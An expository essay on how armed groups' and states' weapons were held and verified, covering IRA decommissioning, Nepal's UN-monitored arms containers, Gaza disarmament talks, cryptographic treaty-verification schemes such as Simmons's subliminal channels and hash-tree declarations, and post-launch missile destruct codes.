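The IRA fought for nearly three decades to end British rule in Northern Ireland. After it declared a ceasefire in the 1990s, unionists, who wanted the region to stay in the United Kingdom, refused to share power with the IRA's political ally, Sinn Féin, as long as the IRA kept its weapons. The IRA regarded giving them to Britain as surrender. To get around this, an international panel led by George Mitchell, a former US senator, suggested in 1996 that disarmament take place "to the satisfaction of an independent commission acceptable to all parties". The Independent International Commission on Decommissioning's *Initial Report* cites this wording as part of the commission's mandate.

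Britain and Ireland created the commission by an agreement signed on 26 August 1997. They ended the agreement in 2011 through the UK government's *Exchange of notes between the UK and Ireland*. The commission's first members were a Canadian general, John de Chastelain, an American ambassador, Donald Johnson, and a Finnish brigadier, Tauno Nieminen. They could consult the armed groups, witness the destruction of weapons, keep a record and report to the two governments, but they could not conduct searches.

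"Decommissioning" meant making weapons permanently unusable or inaccessible. A group could hand its weapons to the commission, tell it where to find them, or destroy them itself while the commission watched. New British and Irish laws protected participants from prosecution for possessing the weapons. The laws also restricted forensic tests on the weapons, so participants did not have to fear that the police would link a surrendered weapon to a killing.

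In the Good Friday Agreement of April 1998, the parties promised to use their influence to complete disarmament by May 2000. The IRA had not given up any weapons by then.

### Inspecting the IRA's dumps

Unionists and Sinn Féin had formed a joint government in December 1999, but Britain suspended it ten weeks later over the lack of progress on weapons. On 6 May 2000 the IRA offered to let two outsiders regularly inspect some of its arms dumps and report to the commission. The inspectors were Martti Ahtisaari, a former president of Finland, and Cyril Ramaphosa, a former secretary-general of South Africa's African National Congress (ANC). The ANC had fought a guerrilla war and had friendly relations with Irish republicans, which probably helped make Ramaphosa acceptable to the IRA. Ahtisaari had a long UN career and came from a neutral country.

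The two men visited the dumps that June. They reported that the weapons and explosives were safely stored, and that they had ensured the weapons could not be used without detection. They returned in October and again in May 2001, and found no sign of tampering. In nuclear safeguards terms, the dumps were under seal, but the IRA still owned the weapons and could reach them whenever it wanted.

The offer quickly helped David Trimble, the leader of the largest unionist party, persuade its council to vote 459 to 403 to return to government. But the inspections covered only the dumps that the IRA chose to show, and the weapons in them remained intact. Trimble resigned as head of the government in July 2001 because the IRA had still not disarmed.

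The IRA destroyed a first batch of weapons in October 2001 while the commission watched. By then the IRA was under heavy American pressure. Colombia had arrested three Irish republicans that August on suspicion of training guerrillas, and the attacks of 11 September had made armed groups much less welcome in Washington. The inspections may have made the step easier, but they had gone on for more than a year before the IRA destroyed any weapons.

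### The secret inventory

De Chastelain and his colleagues said almost nothing about what they had seen. After the first event they told the governments that further details would not help to put all arms beyond use. They had to persuade an illegal organisation to keep destroying its weapons, and it could stop if they embarrassed it.

Unionists replied that they could not judge the disarmament without knowing what weapons it covered. In October 2003 the IRA destroyed a third batch as part of a planned series of steps to restore the joint government, which Britain had suspended again a year earlier. De Chastelain said the batch was larger than the previous one but could not say publicly what was in it. Trimble halted the series within hours. In late 2004 Ian Paisley, who by then led the largest unionist party, demanded photographs. The IRA refused, calling the demand an attempt to humiliate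 it, and another deal collapsed.

The compromise was to add witnesses. When the IRA ended its armed campaign in July 2005, it invited two clergymen to watch the destruction of its remaining weapons. Harold Good was a former president of the Methodist Church in Ireland, and Alec Reid was a Catholic priest who had long been a go-between for republicans. On 26 September the commission announced that the IRA had put all its arms beyond use, and both clergymen said they were certain of it. Paisley objected that the IRA had approved the witnesses, and that the public still had no photographs, inventory or account of how the IRA had destroyed the weapons.

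De Chastelain's commission answered that what it had recorded was consistent with estimates from the British and Irish security forces. The estimates were a useful check because they did not come from the IRA. But an intelligence estimate of a hidden arsenal is a range, and a few dozen missing rifles could easily fall within it. In early 2006 a separate body, the Independent Monitoring Commission, said it had received credible reports that some IRA members had kept weapons. De Chastelain's commission consulted the Irish police, who had no such intelligence, and stood by its finding. Both bodies could have been right, since local members may have hidden guns from their own leaders.

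Paisley entered government with Sinn Féin in May 2007 without seeing an inventory. Sinn Féin's agreement that January to support the police and the previous 20 months without a return to war probably reassured unionists more than any inventory could have.

Loyalist groups, the IRA's pro-British opponents, disarmed later under the same commission, which completed that work in 2010. The commission never gave either government an inventory, according to the UK government's *Written Ministerial Statement Final Report of the Independent International Commission on Decommissioning*. In its final report, the Independent International Commission on Decommissioning (2011) disclosed that the US State Department would hold the detailed files. *Decommissioned arms to stay secret*, a news report of the time, says the files cover the guns, munitions and explosives of the IRA and the main loyalist groups,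 and that the full inventory will not be made public. The two governments whose police would have had most use for the files therefore have no access to them, and the unionist objection was never directly answered.

### Nepal's containers

In Nepal, the UN knew exactly which weapons were in storage, but the Maoist rebels kept the key. Their ten-year civil war with the government had killed about 15,000 people, according to Scoop's *Nepal* (2006). In November 2005 the Maoists joined forces with the main political parties against the king, who had taken direct power. Under their 12-point understanding, the UN or another reliable agency would supervise both the rebel force and the royal army until an election, according to Nepal Research. The king gave way to mass protests in April 2006. That August the new government and the Maoists asked the UN to help manage both sides' arms, in separate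 but identical letters to the Secretary-General, according to Inter Press Service.

The two sides signed detailed terms on 28 November, and the UN's envoy, Ian Martin, signed them on 8 December, according to The Daily Star's *UN signs key Nepali arms monitoring deal* (2006). The Maoist fighters moved into seven main camps and smaller ones around them. At the main camps they put their weapons into steel containers, except those needed to guard the camps.

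The UN supplied the single lock on each container, and the Maoist commander of the site held the key. A camera filmed the store day and night, and the UN watched the footage from an office in the camp, according to RAOnline. There was also a siren. Under the *Agreement on the Monitoring of Arms and Armies*, the Maoist unit itself controlled and guarded the special perimeter around the containers.

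If a Maoist commander had unlocked a container at night, the siren would have sounded and the monitors would have seen him on screen. They were unarmed and had no authority to stop him, but they would have recorded the breach and taken it to a joint committee, chaired by the UN, on which Nepal's army also had seats. The army would then have known that the Maoists were rearming, perhaps early enough to prepare.

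The UN registered 3,475 Maoist weapons and 32,250 people, or about one weapon for every nine people. By the end of 2007, after interviews, it had accepted 19,602 of them as genuine fighters and rejected about 4,000, most because they had been under 18 when the ceasefire began. More than 8,000 never came to an interview.

Critics doubted both totals because they thought the Maoists had hidden some of their better weapons and filled the camps with new recruits. A video that came out in May 2009 supported the second charge. In it, the Maoist leader, Prachanda, told his fighters that the force had really numbered 7,000 or 8,000 and that the party had deliberately inflated the figure. The UN could count the rifles in a container and question the people in a camp, but it had no independent record of the force that had fought the war.

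### The army's matching store

Nepal's army had to lock up the same number of weapons as the Maoists, under the same kind of monitoring, and its own officers held the key. Its troops largely stayed in barracks. With more than 90,000 soldiers, the army could store 3,475 weapons without becoming noticeably weaker, whereas the Maoists had put away most of their declared arsenal. But because the army stored an equal number, the Maoists could tell their fighters that they were not surrendering.

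The army came to resent this equality. After the Maoists won the 2008 elections, the army's supporters argued that the UN should stop treating a national army like a former rebel force. Prachanda became prime minister but resigned in May 2009 when the president blocked his attempt to dismiss the army chief. The Maoists went into opposition but did not return to war, although they still had thousands of fighters in the camps and still held the keys.

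The UN mission left on 15 January 2011, when the government refused to keep extending it. A committee of Nepali politicians took over the monitoring, and the Maoists gave it the keys that September, a few days after another of their leaders became prime minister. Under an agreement in November, up to 6,500 former fighters could join the army and the others could leave with cash. Only about 1,400 joined. In April 2012 the army took control of the camps and the remaining weapons.

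### Who would hold Hamas's weapons

The Gaza ceasefire plan of October 2025 called for independent monitors to supervise the territory's demilitarisation. Hamas and the other armed groups were to place their weapons "permanently beyond use", a phrase the IRA had made familiar. *Hollow Promises* (International Crisis Group, 2026) finds that the plan did not specify how much disarmament it required or in what order. Negotiators spent most of the following year arguing over both.

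Hamas officials often cite Northern Ireland, where disarmament took years and accompanied political progress. According to the Crisis Group, they were willing to give rockets, grenade launchers and other heavy weapons to a Palestinian body, which would store them under international monitoring. They would leave rifles and pistols for later talks. Israel rejected this distinction because Hamas had killed people with assault rifles in the October 2023 attack. US principles that The Jerusalem Post reported in early 2026 would have required Hamas's heavy weapons to be destroyed, not stored. Under a proposal made to Hamas in March, the group would have had to give up every weapon within 250 days, with no explicit link to an Israeli withdrawal.

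On 30 July 2026 the Board of Peace, a body that President Trump created and chairs to oversee the ceasefire, announced that Hamas had accepted a 15-point roadmap. The National Committee for the Administration of Gaza, a group of 14 Palestinian technocrats with no declared factional ties, was to collect and store the heavy weapons. Egypt had mediated the choice of members and Israel had approved it. An international verification committee was to check the national committee's work, and a stabilisation force under a US general was to support it. Under the roadmap, "no weapons shall be transferred or handed to Israel or non-Palestinian parties" (ABC News, *Read the full text of the deal for Hamas to disarm*, 2026).

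Axios' *Trump touts "historic" agreement to disarm Hamas, rebuild Gaza* (2026) reported that disarmament was expected to take 200 to 250 days and move through one part of Gaza at a time. Other militias, including those that Israel had armed against Hamas, would also have to surrender their weapons. A Board of Peace source told Eichner and Halabi (2026), in *Gaza deal explained*, that the committee would keep the weapons where Hamas could not reach them and take them out of service there. But The Jerusalem Post pointed out that the roadmap did not specify where the weapons would be stored, who would guard them, how inspectors would get access, or whether any would be destroyed.

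Israeli critics concentrated on this point. Lerner (2026), in *Reject A Gazan Armory Loaded With Rockets Etc. As Demilitarization*, complained that rockets and anti-aircraft weapons would all end up in armouries under Gazan control. The worry is reasonable, because fourteen technocrats with a newly trained police force would be guarding an arsenal among thousands of its former owners, and the stabilisation force might not fight to defend it. Hamas, by contrast, feared losing its weapons while Israeli troops held more than half of Gaza and continued air strikes.

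Personal weapons were also disputed. The roadmap made them subject to Palestinian law, with the committee issuing licences. JINSA, a Washington institute that promotes US-Israeli security cooperation, warned in *Assessing the Roadmap for Gaza* (2026) that Hamas might not have to surrender some light weapons. According to the Board's explanatory document, published by the Center for Israel Education (2026), Palestinian law prohibits assault rifles. If that is correct and the committee could enforce the law, the two sides were closer than they appeared.

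### The Board changes its terms

The roadmap linked disarmament to a phased Israeli withdrawal. On 31 July the Board's envoy, Nickolay Mladenov, said that the two "must move in lockstep". After he met Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, on 3 August, the Board announced that Israeli forces would withdraw beyond their existing line only after Hamas had given up everything, including light weapons and tunnels. Netanyahu still publicly rejected the roadmap on 9 August. On 17 August Jared Kushner, Trump's son-in-law and envoy, gave Hamas 60 to 90 days to start surrendering its weapons, and said the United States would otherwise back Israel to "finish the job".

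The Board, as overseer, had therefore dropped the arrangement's central condition within four days, after meeting one of the parties. Hamas had agreed to give up its weapons in return for that condition. The Board could argue that it had to bring Israel back in, because a deal Israel refused to carry out was worthless.

Kushner's longer deadline expired in mid-November with Hamas still armed. On 29 November Israel agreed to admit an "initial pilot" of the stabilisation force, and its foreign minister said the next day that the troops would come from Morocco and Uganda, according to AsiaOne's *Board of Peace officials brief Trump and UN on Gaza developments* (2026). Mladenov, speaking to the UN Security Council, blamed both Israel and Hamas for the delays. Hamas repeated that it would deal with its weapons as the roadmap provided, and Netanyahu accused it of blatantly violating its commitments.

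The force's job was also in dispute. DeCamp (2026), in *Hamas Says It's Committed to US-Backed Disarmament Proposal*, noted that Israel described the force's sole mission as disarming Hamas, while the roadmap gave that task to the Palestinian committee and used the foreign troops mainly as a buffer. Israel was reportedly still keeping the committee out of Gaza, and the force had not yet arrived, so neither was there to receive the weapons. Magdy and Eastwood (2026), in *Stability force could be in Gaza in a month*, reported that on 4 December Mladenov said he expected the force within 30 to 60 days and the training of Palestinian police in Egypt "very soon".

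### Why the owners left their weapons alone

The political settlement probably did more to keep Nepal's containers shut than the cameras did. The Maoists took seats in an interim parliament in January 2007, the same week the UN began registering their weapons, and won an election the next year. Opening the containers would have put those gains at risk. The IRA also had political gains to lose, since its allied party had a growing vote and a place in government. Hamas would have to give up both its weapons and its government, with no share of power in return and only a conditional "pathway" to a Palestinian state.

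The importance of symmetry is less clear. Britain never put its own weapons under the commission, although it did dismantle watchtowers and withdraw troops as the IRA disarmed. In Nepal, the army stored as many weapons as the Maoists did, but the effect on the two sides was very unequal. Strict equality was apparently unnecessary, but in both cases the weaker side could point to something the stronger side had given up. In Gaza, Israel was to withdraw, and a plan that The Jerusalem Post described earlier in 2026 would also have required it to remove tanks and heavy artillery from the areas it held. Israel could send troops and tanks back within hours, whereas Hamas would need months or years to replace a destroyed arsenal, so the order of the steps matters more to Hamas than it appears from a timetable.

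The IRA and the Maoists seem to have found it easier to begin because they could take their weapons back. The IRA allowed inspections 16 months before it destroyed anything, and the Maoists held their own keys for more than four years. Neither had to trust the monitors with much, because the monitors could only report. But this works only if the other side can tolerate the risk of rearmament. Nepal's army could, since it was far stronger than the Maoists and would have had some warning. Israel is also much stronger than Hamas, but since October 2023 its government has refused to accept any arrangement that might let Hamas rearm.

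If the Maoists had other weapons outside the containers, as their critics suspected, they would have had little need to break in, so the untouched locks would be weak evidence of their intentions.

In all three cases, a state faced an armed group. Britain, Nepal and Israel could each keep almost all of their military strength while outsiders dealt with their opponents' weapons. Two rival states of similar power could not both have that advantage. The successful cases also had an end point. Nepal finished with one army, and the IRA dissolved its fighting units while its political allies helped to govern. Two rival states would each keep an army and an arms industry, so a custodian would need to keep the trust of both for as long as the rivalry lasted.

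## Cryptographic seals for treaty data and military secrets

Unionists in Northern Ireland had to take General de Chastelain's word for an inventory they could not read. If his commission had published a hash of the inventory in 2005, its contents would have stayed secret, but any later change to it could have been detected. Cryptographers have been working on tools of this kind for arms control since the 1970s. Most of their schemes have never been used outside the laboratory, and the main exception is for sensors that monitor for nuclear tests.

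### A sensor on the other side's soil

Suppose two rivals agree to stop testing nuclear weapons, and each lets the other bury seismometers on its territory. The state where an instrument is buried is the host, and the state that receives its readings is the monitor. The monitor fears that the host will set off a bomb and send a recording that shows no explosion. The host fears that the instrument will send out more than seismic data, so it wants to read every message before it leaves the country, but handling the messages would also give it a good opportunity to forge one.

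Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, worked on this problem for many years. Protecting the instruments physically was fairly easy. According to the textbook chapter *Nuclear Command and Control*, the designers put them in a steel tube, lowered it into a drill hole and filled the hole with concrete. The assembly was so solid that the seismometers would probably detect any attempt to tamper with them.

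The data were harder to protect. Campbell, Craft and Snyder (1997), also of Sandia, describe a compromise from the early 1970s. The sensor used a secret key to calculate a short authentication code for each reading and sent the two together. The monitor had the same key and could check the code. The host could read the data but not check the code, because the key used to check codes could also produce them. The host therefore had to let the codes leave the country without knowing what the digits meant.

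As Simmons (1985) explained in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, the monitor could hand over the key after each message, but by then any hidden information would already have been sent. Public-key cryptography, introduced in 1976, offered a better answer. The host can use the sensor's public key to check each message before forwarding it, but cannot forge one.

### A signature from each party

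This still left open what would happen in a dispute. Suppose the monitor shows the United Nations a signed record of an explosion. If the monitor created the signing key, the host can claim that the monitor forged the record. If the host created it, the monitor has no reason to trust any of the readings.

*How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* (Simmons, 1988) proposed linking two or more authentication channels, with each party supplying its own. For example, a sealed package might contain three signing modules, one each from the monitor, the host and a third state. When the sensor records a tremor, the monitor's module signs the reading, the host's module signs the reading and the first signature, and the third state's module signs all of that. Each party holds all three public keys and can read the data at every stage, while the private signing keys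 stay secret.

Forging a record that passes all three checks would require all three private keys, so no two parties could do it without the third. Each party has to trust only the module it supplied. If the host published its private key and said that anybody could now have signed the record, the monitor and the third state could still rely on their own signatures. According to Simmons's 1988 abstract, an outside arbiter could also be convinced that the data were authentic. He called this a complete technical solution, reached after nearly two decades of development.

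A state might disown a signature by claiming that the official in charge of the key had defected, so the package would generate its keys internally after both sides had sealed it. If one side built the devices, the other would suspect hidden functions. One remedy was for the builder to supply several and let the other side dismantle a sample. If the builder supplied ten and the other side took apart nine at random, a single rigged device would have a one in ten chance of being the one buried.

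In *Novel Applications of Cryptography in Digital Communications*, Omura described a scheme in which the sensor would send each signed block of data to both the United States and the Soviet Union, and perhaps to a UN site as well. The UN would be a custodian only in a weak sense. If it altered its copy, the signatures would no longer match, and if it lost the copy, the two states would still have theirs.

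Simmons assumed that the sensor worked and that any cheating would involve the data. A signature cannot show that the instrument is in the right place, and Campbell and colleagues note that seismic readings are essentially worthless to someone who does not know where they were recorded. They also point out that if the monitor receives data only on request, its requests show the host what it suspects, and the host might learn to time its tests to escape attention. The monitor can avoid this by also receiving a lot of unrequested data or by encrypting its requests.

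### Hiding a message in the authentication

While working on treaty verification, Simmons discovered that a host could check every message, find nothing wrong and still let secrets out. He called this hidden route a subliminal channel.

*The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998) traces the discovery to a plan the United States was considering in 1978. The plan would let the Soviet Union verify how many Minuteman missiles stood in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. Trucks would move 100 missiles around the field, with some trips carrying dummy loads. A Soviet sensor in each silo would report only whether a missile was there, and would sign its answer. If the sensor could secretly transmit ten more bits, each a 0 or a 1, Moscow could identify the silo, because ten bits can distinguish 1,024 places.

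The details of the story are uncertain. ScienceBlogs' *Revisited the mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (2018) reports a reader's objection that the SALT II treaty, the supposed basis for the plan, did not require a cut in Minuteman missiles. It suggests that Simmons may have confused them with the later MX missile. According to Simmons, the United States dropped the plan because of its cost rather than the flaw. The flaw is well established, since Simmons set out the mathematics in his 1985 paper.

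His simplest example hides one bit. The sensor has two secret keys for encrypting its messages, but the host believes it has only one. The first key might mean 0 and the second 1. The public key decrypts the output of either one into the same innocent message, so the host sees "no missile" and lets the transmission through. The monitor knows both secret keys, so it can encrypt "no missile" with each and see which result matches what the sensor sent.

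The hidden bit makes forgery easier. Suppose each reading is 48 bits long and the sensor adds 16 zeros before encrypting the whole block. The receiver accepts a block only if it decrypts to something ending in 16 zeros. A forger who sends a random block then has a 1 in 65,536 (2¹⁶) chance of fooling the receiver. If every reading has two valid encrypted forms instead of one, there are twice as many acceptable blocks and the forger's chance doubles. In general, if a message has *r* bits of authentication and *l* of them carry hidden content, only *r* − *l* are left for security.

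| Bits hidden | Bits left for security | Chance that a random forgery succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 1 in 65,536 |
| 1 | 15 | 1 in 32,768 |
| 10 | 6 | 1 in 64 |
| 15 | 1 | 1 in 2 |

A monitor that used ten bits to locate a silo would therefore have made its own sensor's reports much easier to forge. This might have discouraged the monitor, but some digital signature schemes removed the trade-off. In cryptographer Taher ElGamal's scheme, a signed message is about three times as long as the message alone. One third is the message, one third provides the security, and Simmons found that the remaining third could carry hidden content. This is possible because the signer chooses a random number for each signature, and can choose one that encodes a message for an accomplice.

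The accomplice does not need the signing key. A signer who wants to report silo 613 can write it in binary as 1001100101, then keep trying random numbers until that string appears at an agreed place in the signature. This takes about 1,000 attempts on average, which is trivial for a computer. The result looks to the host like any other valid signature. By 1998, Simmons wrote, the most popular signature schemes could hide a couple of hundred bits.

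The host can require a scheme such as RSA in a form that leaves the signer no random number to choose. *Subliminal-Free Authentication and Signature* (Desmedt, 1988) proposed a more active role for the host. In this scheme, the sensor proves that a message is genuine by answering random questions from the monitor, and the host sits between them and changes the numbers they exchange. The host multiplies what the sensor sends by a secret random number and adjusts the later answer to match. The monitor's check still works, but if the sensor picked the number 5 as a signal, the host might turn it into 7 one day and 2 the next. The sensor could still send one bit by giving a wrong answer and halting the exchange, but the host would notice.

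This protection makes the evidence less useful in a dispute. The authentication in Desmedt's practical scheme expires once the monitor has checked it, so the monitor has nothing to show an arbiter later. He also described a version that produces lasting signatures, but conceded that it was less practical. Neither version stops a sensor from sending a code by varying the timing of its transmissions, so that problem requires a separate remedy.

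### Signed data in the test-ban network

Sandia later built equipment for signing treaty data. *Public-key data authentication for treaty verification* (1992) describes a module based on the US government's Digital Signature Standard. That standard uses a random number for each signature, so a host would have wanted to know who had programmed the module.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996. That year another Sandia report, *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty*, recommended that all critical stations in the treaty's monitoring network use public-key authentication. Craft's *A key management concept for the CTBT International Monitoring System* then proposed a system for managing the keys. The treaty has never entered into force, but the network is running. Its stations digitally sign their data and send them to a centre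 in Vienna, which shares them with member states.

The network has less need for the full chain of signatures that Simmons designed. Its seismic data are not secret, and host countries generally run the stations themselves, so they have less reason to fear a foreign device in their soil. The signatures mainly protect the other members against a host altering its own readings.

The original problem returns with nuclear warheads, because the host has real secrets to protect. Benz, Tolk and Tanner (2014) described a "Red Box" for monitoring them. The box checks that data come from authentic monitoring equipment, signs the data and sends them to the host. The host reviews the signed data before forwarding them to the monitor. It could withhold a record but could not change one without invalidating the signature.

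### Revealing a declaration one site at a time

A state may be willing to disclose its weapons eventually but not all at once. In talks with North Korea, the United States wanted a complete declaration of nuclear and missile sites early on. North Korea had reason to see this as a request for a target list, which the United States would still have if the talks collapsed.

Philippe, Glaser and Felten (2018), in *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*, proposed a way around this. North Korea would write the full declaration at the start but hand over only one code calculated from it. It would then reveal the sites one at a time as the talks progressed, and the United States could check that each had been in the original declaration. The code is the root of a hash tree. To calculate it, a computer hashes each record, combines the hashes in pairs, hashes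 each pair, and repeats the process until one hash is left.

Suppose there are four sites, and hashing their records, each with a secret random string added, gives the codes 12, 45, 7 and 30. A toy rule for combining two codes is to double the first, triple the second, add the results, divide by 101 and keep the remainder. Sites 1 and 2 give 24 + 135 = 159, which leaves 58. Sites 3 and 4 give 14 + 90 = 104, which leaves 3. Combining 58 and 3 gives 116 + 9 = 125, which leaves 24. North Korea publishes only the root, 24.

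A year later, North Korea reveals Site 4 by handing over the record, its random string, and the codes 7 and 58. The Americans hash the record and get 30, combine 7 with 30 to get 3, then combine 58 with 3 to get 24. This matches the published root, so Site 4 was in the original declaration. The Americans learn nothing about the other three sites from the two codes. If North Korea had changed the record so that it hashed to 31, the same steps would have given 33, which doesn't match the root. A cheat could easily find another record with the same hash under this toy rule, so the real scheme needs a proper hash function.

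The full scheme also fixes each site's location. Philippe and colleagues laid a grid over North Korea with points one minute of latitude and longitude apart, or roughly a mile. The grid covers seven degrees by six, which gives 7 × 6 × 60² = 151,200 points. Every point has its own place in the tree, though they expected only 100 to 200 to contain a site. The rest hold a commitment to "nothing here". An 18-digit binary number gives the path from the root to any point, so North Korea would have to supply only 18 other codes to reveal one site.

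Each record can have layers too. The first might give the type of site and its status, along with the hash of a second layer that lists warheads, missiles, uranium and plutonium. North Korea could open the second layer shortly before an inspection. The first layer would also include a random number supplied by the inspectors, to prove that North Korea prepared the record after receiving the number.

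A commitment doesn't prove that the declaration was true when it was made, so inspectors still have to visit the sites, and it matters who chooses the order. Suppose North Korea declared 150 sites and lied about ten. If inspectors picked 20 at random, they would have about a 77 percent chance of visiting at least one of the ten. If North Korea picked, it could leave all ten until last. Philippe and colleagues acknowledge that random choice would give the United States more confidence and that North Korea might prefer to decide the order.

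To find sites missing from the declaration, the United States could name a place it suspected, and North Korea would then open that point on the grid. If it had declared a site there, both sides would wait for a later inspection. If the point was empty, North Korea would have to admit a special inspection. This would work best if the United States could make only a limited number of requests, since otherwise it could search the map point by point. Another weakness, familiar from Uiju airfield in 1953, is that North Korea could still refuse to let inspectors in after the tree proved that a site was undeclared.

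The proposal is called an escrow, but North Korea would keep the declaration itself, and the United States would hold only the code. North Korea could still destroy the declaration or refuse to open it, as Iran could with the camera recordings it kept in 2021.

### Passports for warheads

The hash tree suits a declaration that a state makes once. States move, repair and eventually dismantle warheads, so a treaty that limited warheads directly would need records that keep changing. American and Russian treaties have mostly counted missiles, bombers and launchers, which are easier to see. They left out shorter-range nuclear weapons. The US government estimates that Russia has between 1,000 and 2,000 of these.

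*Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) describes a "passport" for each warhead. Every time something happens to the warhead, its owner adds an entry with the time, place, operation, parts and people involved. The other country receives only a cryptographic commitment, a code that fixes the entry's contents without revealing them. Each entry also contains the previous entry's code, so rewriting an old entry would break the chain.

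Each commitment comes with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here the statement is that the new entry follows the treaty's rules, for example that the warhead is at a permitted location and its journey took a reasonable time. Russia could confirm that an American entry followed the rules without learning where the warhead was. It also could not tell from the commitments alone how many warheads the United States had.

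At agreed intervals, each side could ask the other to open parts of some entries. In one of the paper's examples, the United States takes a warhead out of service at its Pantex plant in Texas and then does maintenance on it. Russia later asks about the second entry and learns the operation, the location and the link to the previous entry. Because maintenance does not move a warhead, Russia can work out that the warhead was already at Pantex when the United States made the first entry, even though that entry is still closed.

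Neither country would trust a hash function chosen by the other, so the design uses an American one and a Russian one and joins the two results. Substituting a false record would require breaking both functions. Joining the results does less to protect secrecy, because an enemy who could work back from either one would recover the hidden record. Philippe and colleagues suggest more elaborate combinations that preserve each property the scheme needs as long as at least one of the functions has it.

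The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, an American research institute, proposed the system in 2021 and demonstrated a prototype to the State Department in 2023. The demonstration did not test the system between two rivals. Former US officials helped develop the rules, and all the institutions that Perry and Zhukov list as consulted were American.

The system also depends on the two countries' own warhead databases. Perry and Zhukov argue that these are probably accurate, because a state that kept false records might lose track of a real warhead, and because foreign intelligence might notice the discrepancies. These are good reasons to doubt that a state would falsify thousands of entries, but they are less persuasive if it left out only 20 warheads from the start, since a warhead with no passport would never produce an entry for the other side to question.

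### Sealed records of each attack

Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, applied the same ideas to a ban on autonomous weapons. Their proposed treaty would keep remotely controlled weapons legal but require a person to choose every target and order every attack, with narrow exceptions such as defences against incoming missiles. Gubrud and Altmann considered it "virtually impossible" to verify that a drone's software has no autonomous mode, and thought states would find the attempt far too intrusive.

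They proposed checking individual attacks afterwards instead. The operator's console would record what the operator saw, a video of the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and the identities of the operator and the commander. The state would keep this record, and a sealed device at the console would store only the time of the command and a hash of the record. They called the device a "glass box" because both sides would know its design. Inspectors from a treaty organisation would collect the hashes and times on regular visits. Anyone who stole the organisation's whole archive would get "only strings of gibberish".

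A second glass box on the weapon would record when the weapon fired and receive the code from the console. Suppose the console's box records a command at 09:14:05 and the drone's box records a shot at 09:14:07. The command came before the shot, and the code on the drone shows that the drone was in contact with that console. If the drone had fired at 09:14:03, or had no matching code, the organisation would have grounds to ask for the full record. The state could then reveal selected parts, and the hash would show whether it had altered them.

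This is harder to cheat than an ordinary log, because the state would have to fake the evidence at the moment of the attack. But Gubrud and Altmann admit that it is difficult to prove that a particular person gave a command, and an operator might simply press a button whenever the machine prompted him. A state could also keep unregistered drones with no glass box, though Gubrud and Altmann expected militarily useful autonomous weapons to need extensive testing, which would be hard to hide on a large scale.

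This treaty would have banned both fleets in the imaginary border clash between A and B, because they were autonomous. Similar boxes on the drones could have helped investigators establish afterwards that A's fleet fired first, but they would not have stopped the exchange.

### What still needs a decision

The earlier custodians often had to keep a record as well as judge what it meant. Cryptography can replace much of the record-keeping. With hashes and signatures, rivals can keep their own records, or leave copies with people they distrust, and still detect changes. They no longer need a neutral state to vouch that a document is the original, though somebody may still have to make sure it does not disappear.

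An arbiter could use Simmons's signatures to confirm that a tremor was recorded at 09:14, but would still have to decide whether it came from a bomb or an earthquake. The same limit appears in Perry and Zhukov's example of a Russian train carrying a warhead from Trekhgorny to Komsomolsk-na-Amure. The treaty allows 72 to 80 hours for the trip, but a blizzard buries the track and delays the train by 24 hours. Russia cannot prove that the journey followed the rules, so it marks the entry as an exception and explains why. The mathematics can show that Russia attached this explanation to this entry, but the United States has to decide whether to believe it. It can accept the explanation or take it to a joint commission.

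An automatic circuit breaker, like the one the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law proposed, would trip without waiting for anyone. But people would have to set its threshold before the crisis, without knowing whether a false alarm or an invasion would trip it.

A drone could use a halt key to confirm in a fraction of a second that a stop message came from the agreed custodian, but not that the custodian was right to send it.

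## Proposals to destroy nuclear missiles after launch

Proposals to call off weapons by code after launch are older than autonomous drones. In *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction* (1990), Sherman Frankel, a physicist at the University of Pennsylvania, described a system that would let a country destroy its own nuclear missile in flight after an accidental or unauthorised launch. Nobody ever built the system. It is the closest technical precedent for a halt key, but only the missile's owner would have held the code, and much of the design was meant to stop anyone else from using it.

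### The accidents agreement of 1971

On 30 September 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement to reduce the risk of nuclear war. If an accident or an unauthorised act threatened to cause a nuclear explosion, they had to notify each other at once. The side that owned the weapon also had to make every effort to "render harmless or destroy such weapon without its causing damage".

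The United States had no way to destroy a nuclear missile after it left its silo. Frankel searched the archives of the Air Force and several defence contractors and asked former officials, including two secretaries of defence, but found no official study of the problem. The agreement arguably didn't require a destruct system, since a duty to make every effort after an accident is not clearly a duty to install equipment beforehand. But Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, wrote in 1980 that the agreement created an obligation to make "every feasible effort" to prevent an accidental nuclear war. A destruct system was feasible, because test missiles already had one.

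During a missile test, a range safety officer can destroy the missile by remote control if it goes off course. In the third test of the Trident II, a submarine-launched missile, the officer came within seconds of doing so. The National Interest's *The U.S. Navy Wants Nuclear Missiles That Self-Destruct Themselves* describes a later Navy plan for test missiles that self-destruct automatically. Deployed nuclear missiles still had no self-destruct mechanism 45 years after the agreement, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists (2016), an American group that campaigns on nuclear risks.

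### From launch to proof

If a rogue officer fired a missile from Montana at Russia, it would arrive in about 30 minutes. In that time, Frankel's system would have to detect the launch, get a decision to abort, send the code, destroy the warhead and convince Russia that the warhead was gone.

A launch is fairly easy to detect. Sensors near the silo or a radar beside the missile field could report it, and the satellites that detected the hot exhaust of Soviet missiles could already detect that of American ones. Cruise missiles give off too little heat for satellites to detect, so Frankel suggested that each carry a small transmitter to signal its launch. The signal could be delayed so that it would not reveal the position of the ship or submarine.

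Under Frankel's rules, only people with the authority to order a launch could decide that a launch was unauthorised. At lower levels, different people would be responsible for launching missiles and for destroying them, so that an officer who launched a missile without authorisation could not also block its destruction. If the president delegated the power to launch during a crisis, the power to destroy missiles after launch would have to go to the same level.

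The code would be a string of 32 random digits, each a 0 or a 1, matching a string stored in the missile. Frankel preferred this to an encrypted order such as "destroy the weapon", because an enemy who intercepted enough encrypted orders might learn to read them, but could not use one random number to work out the next.

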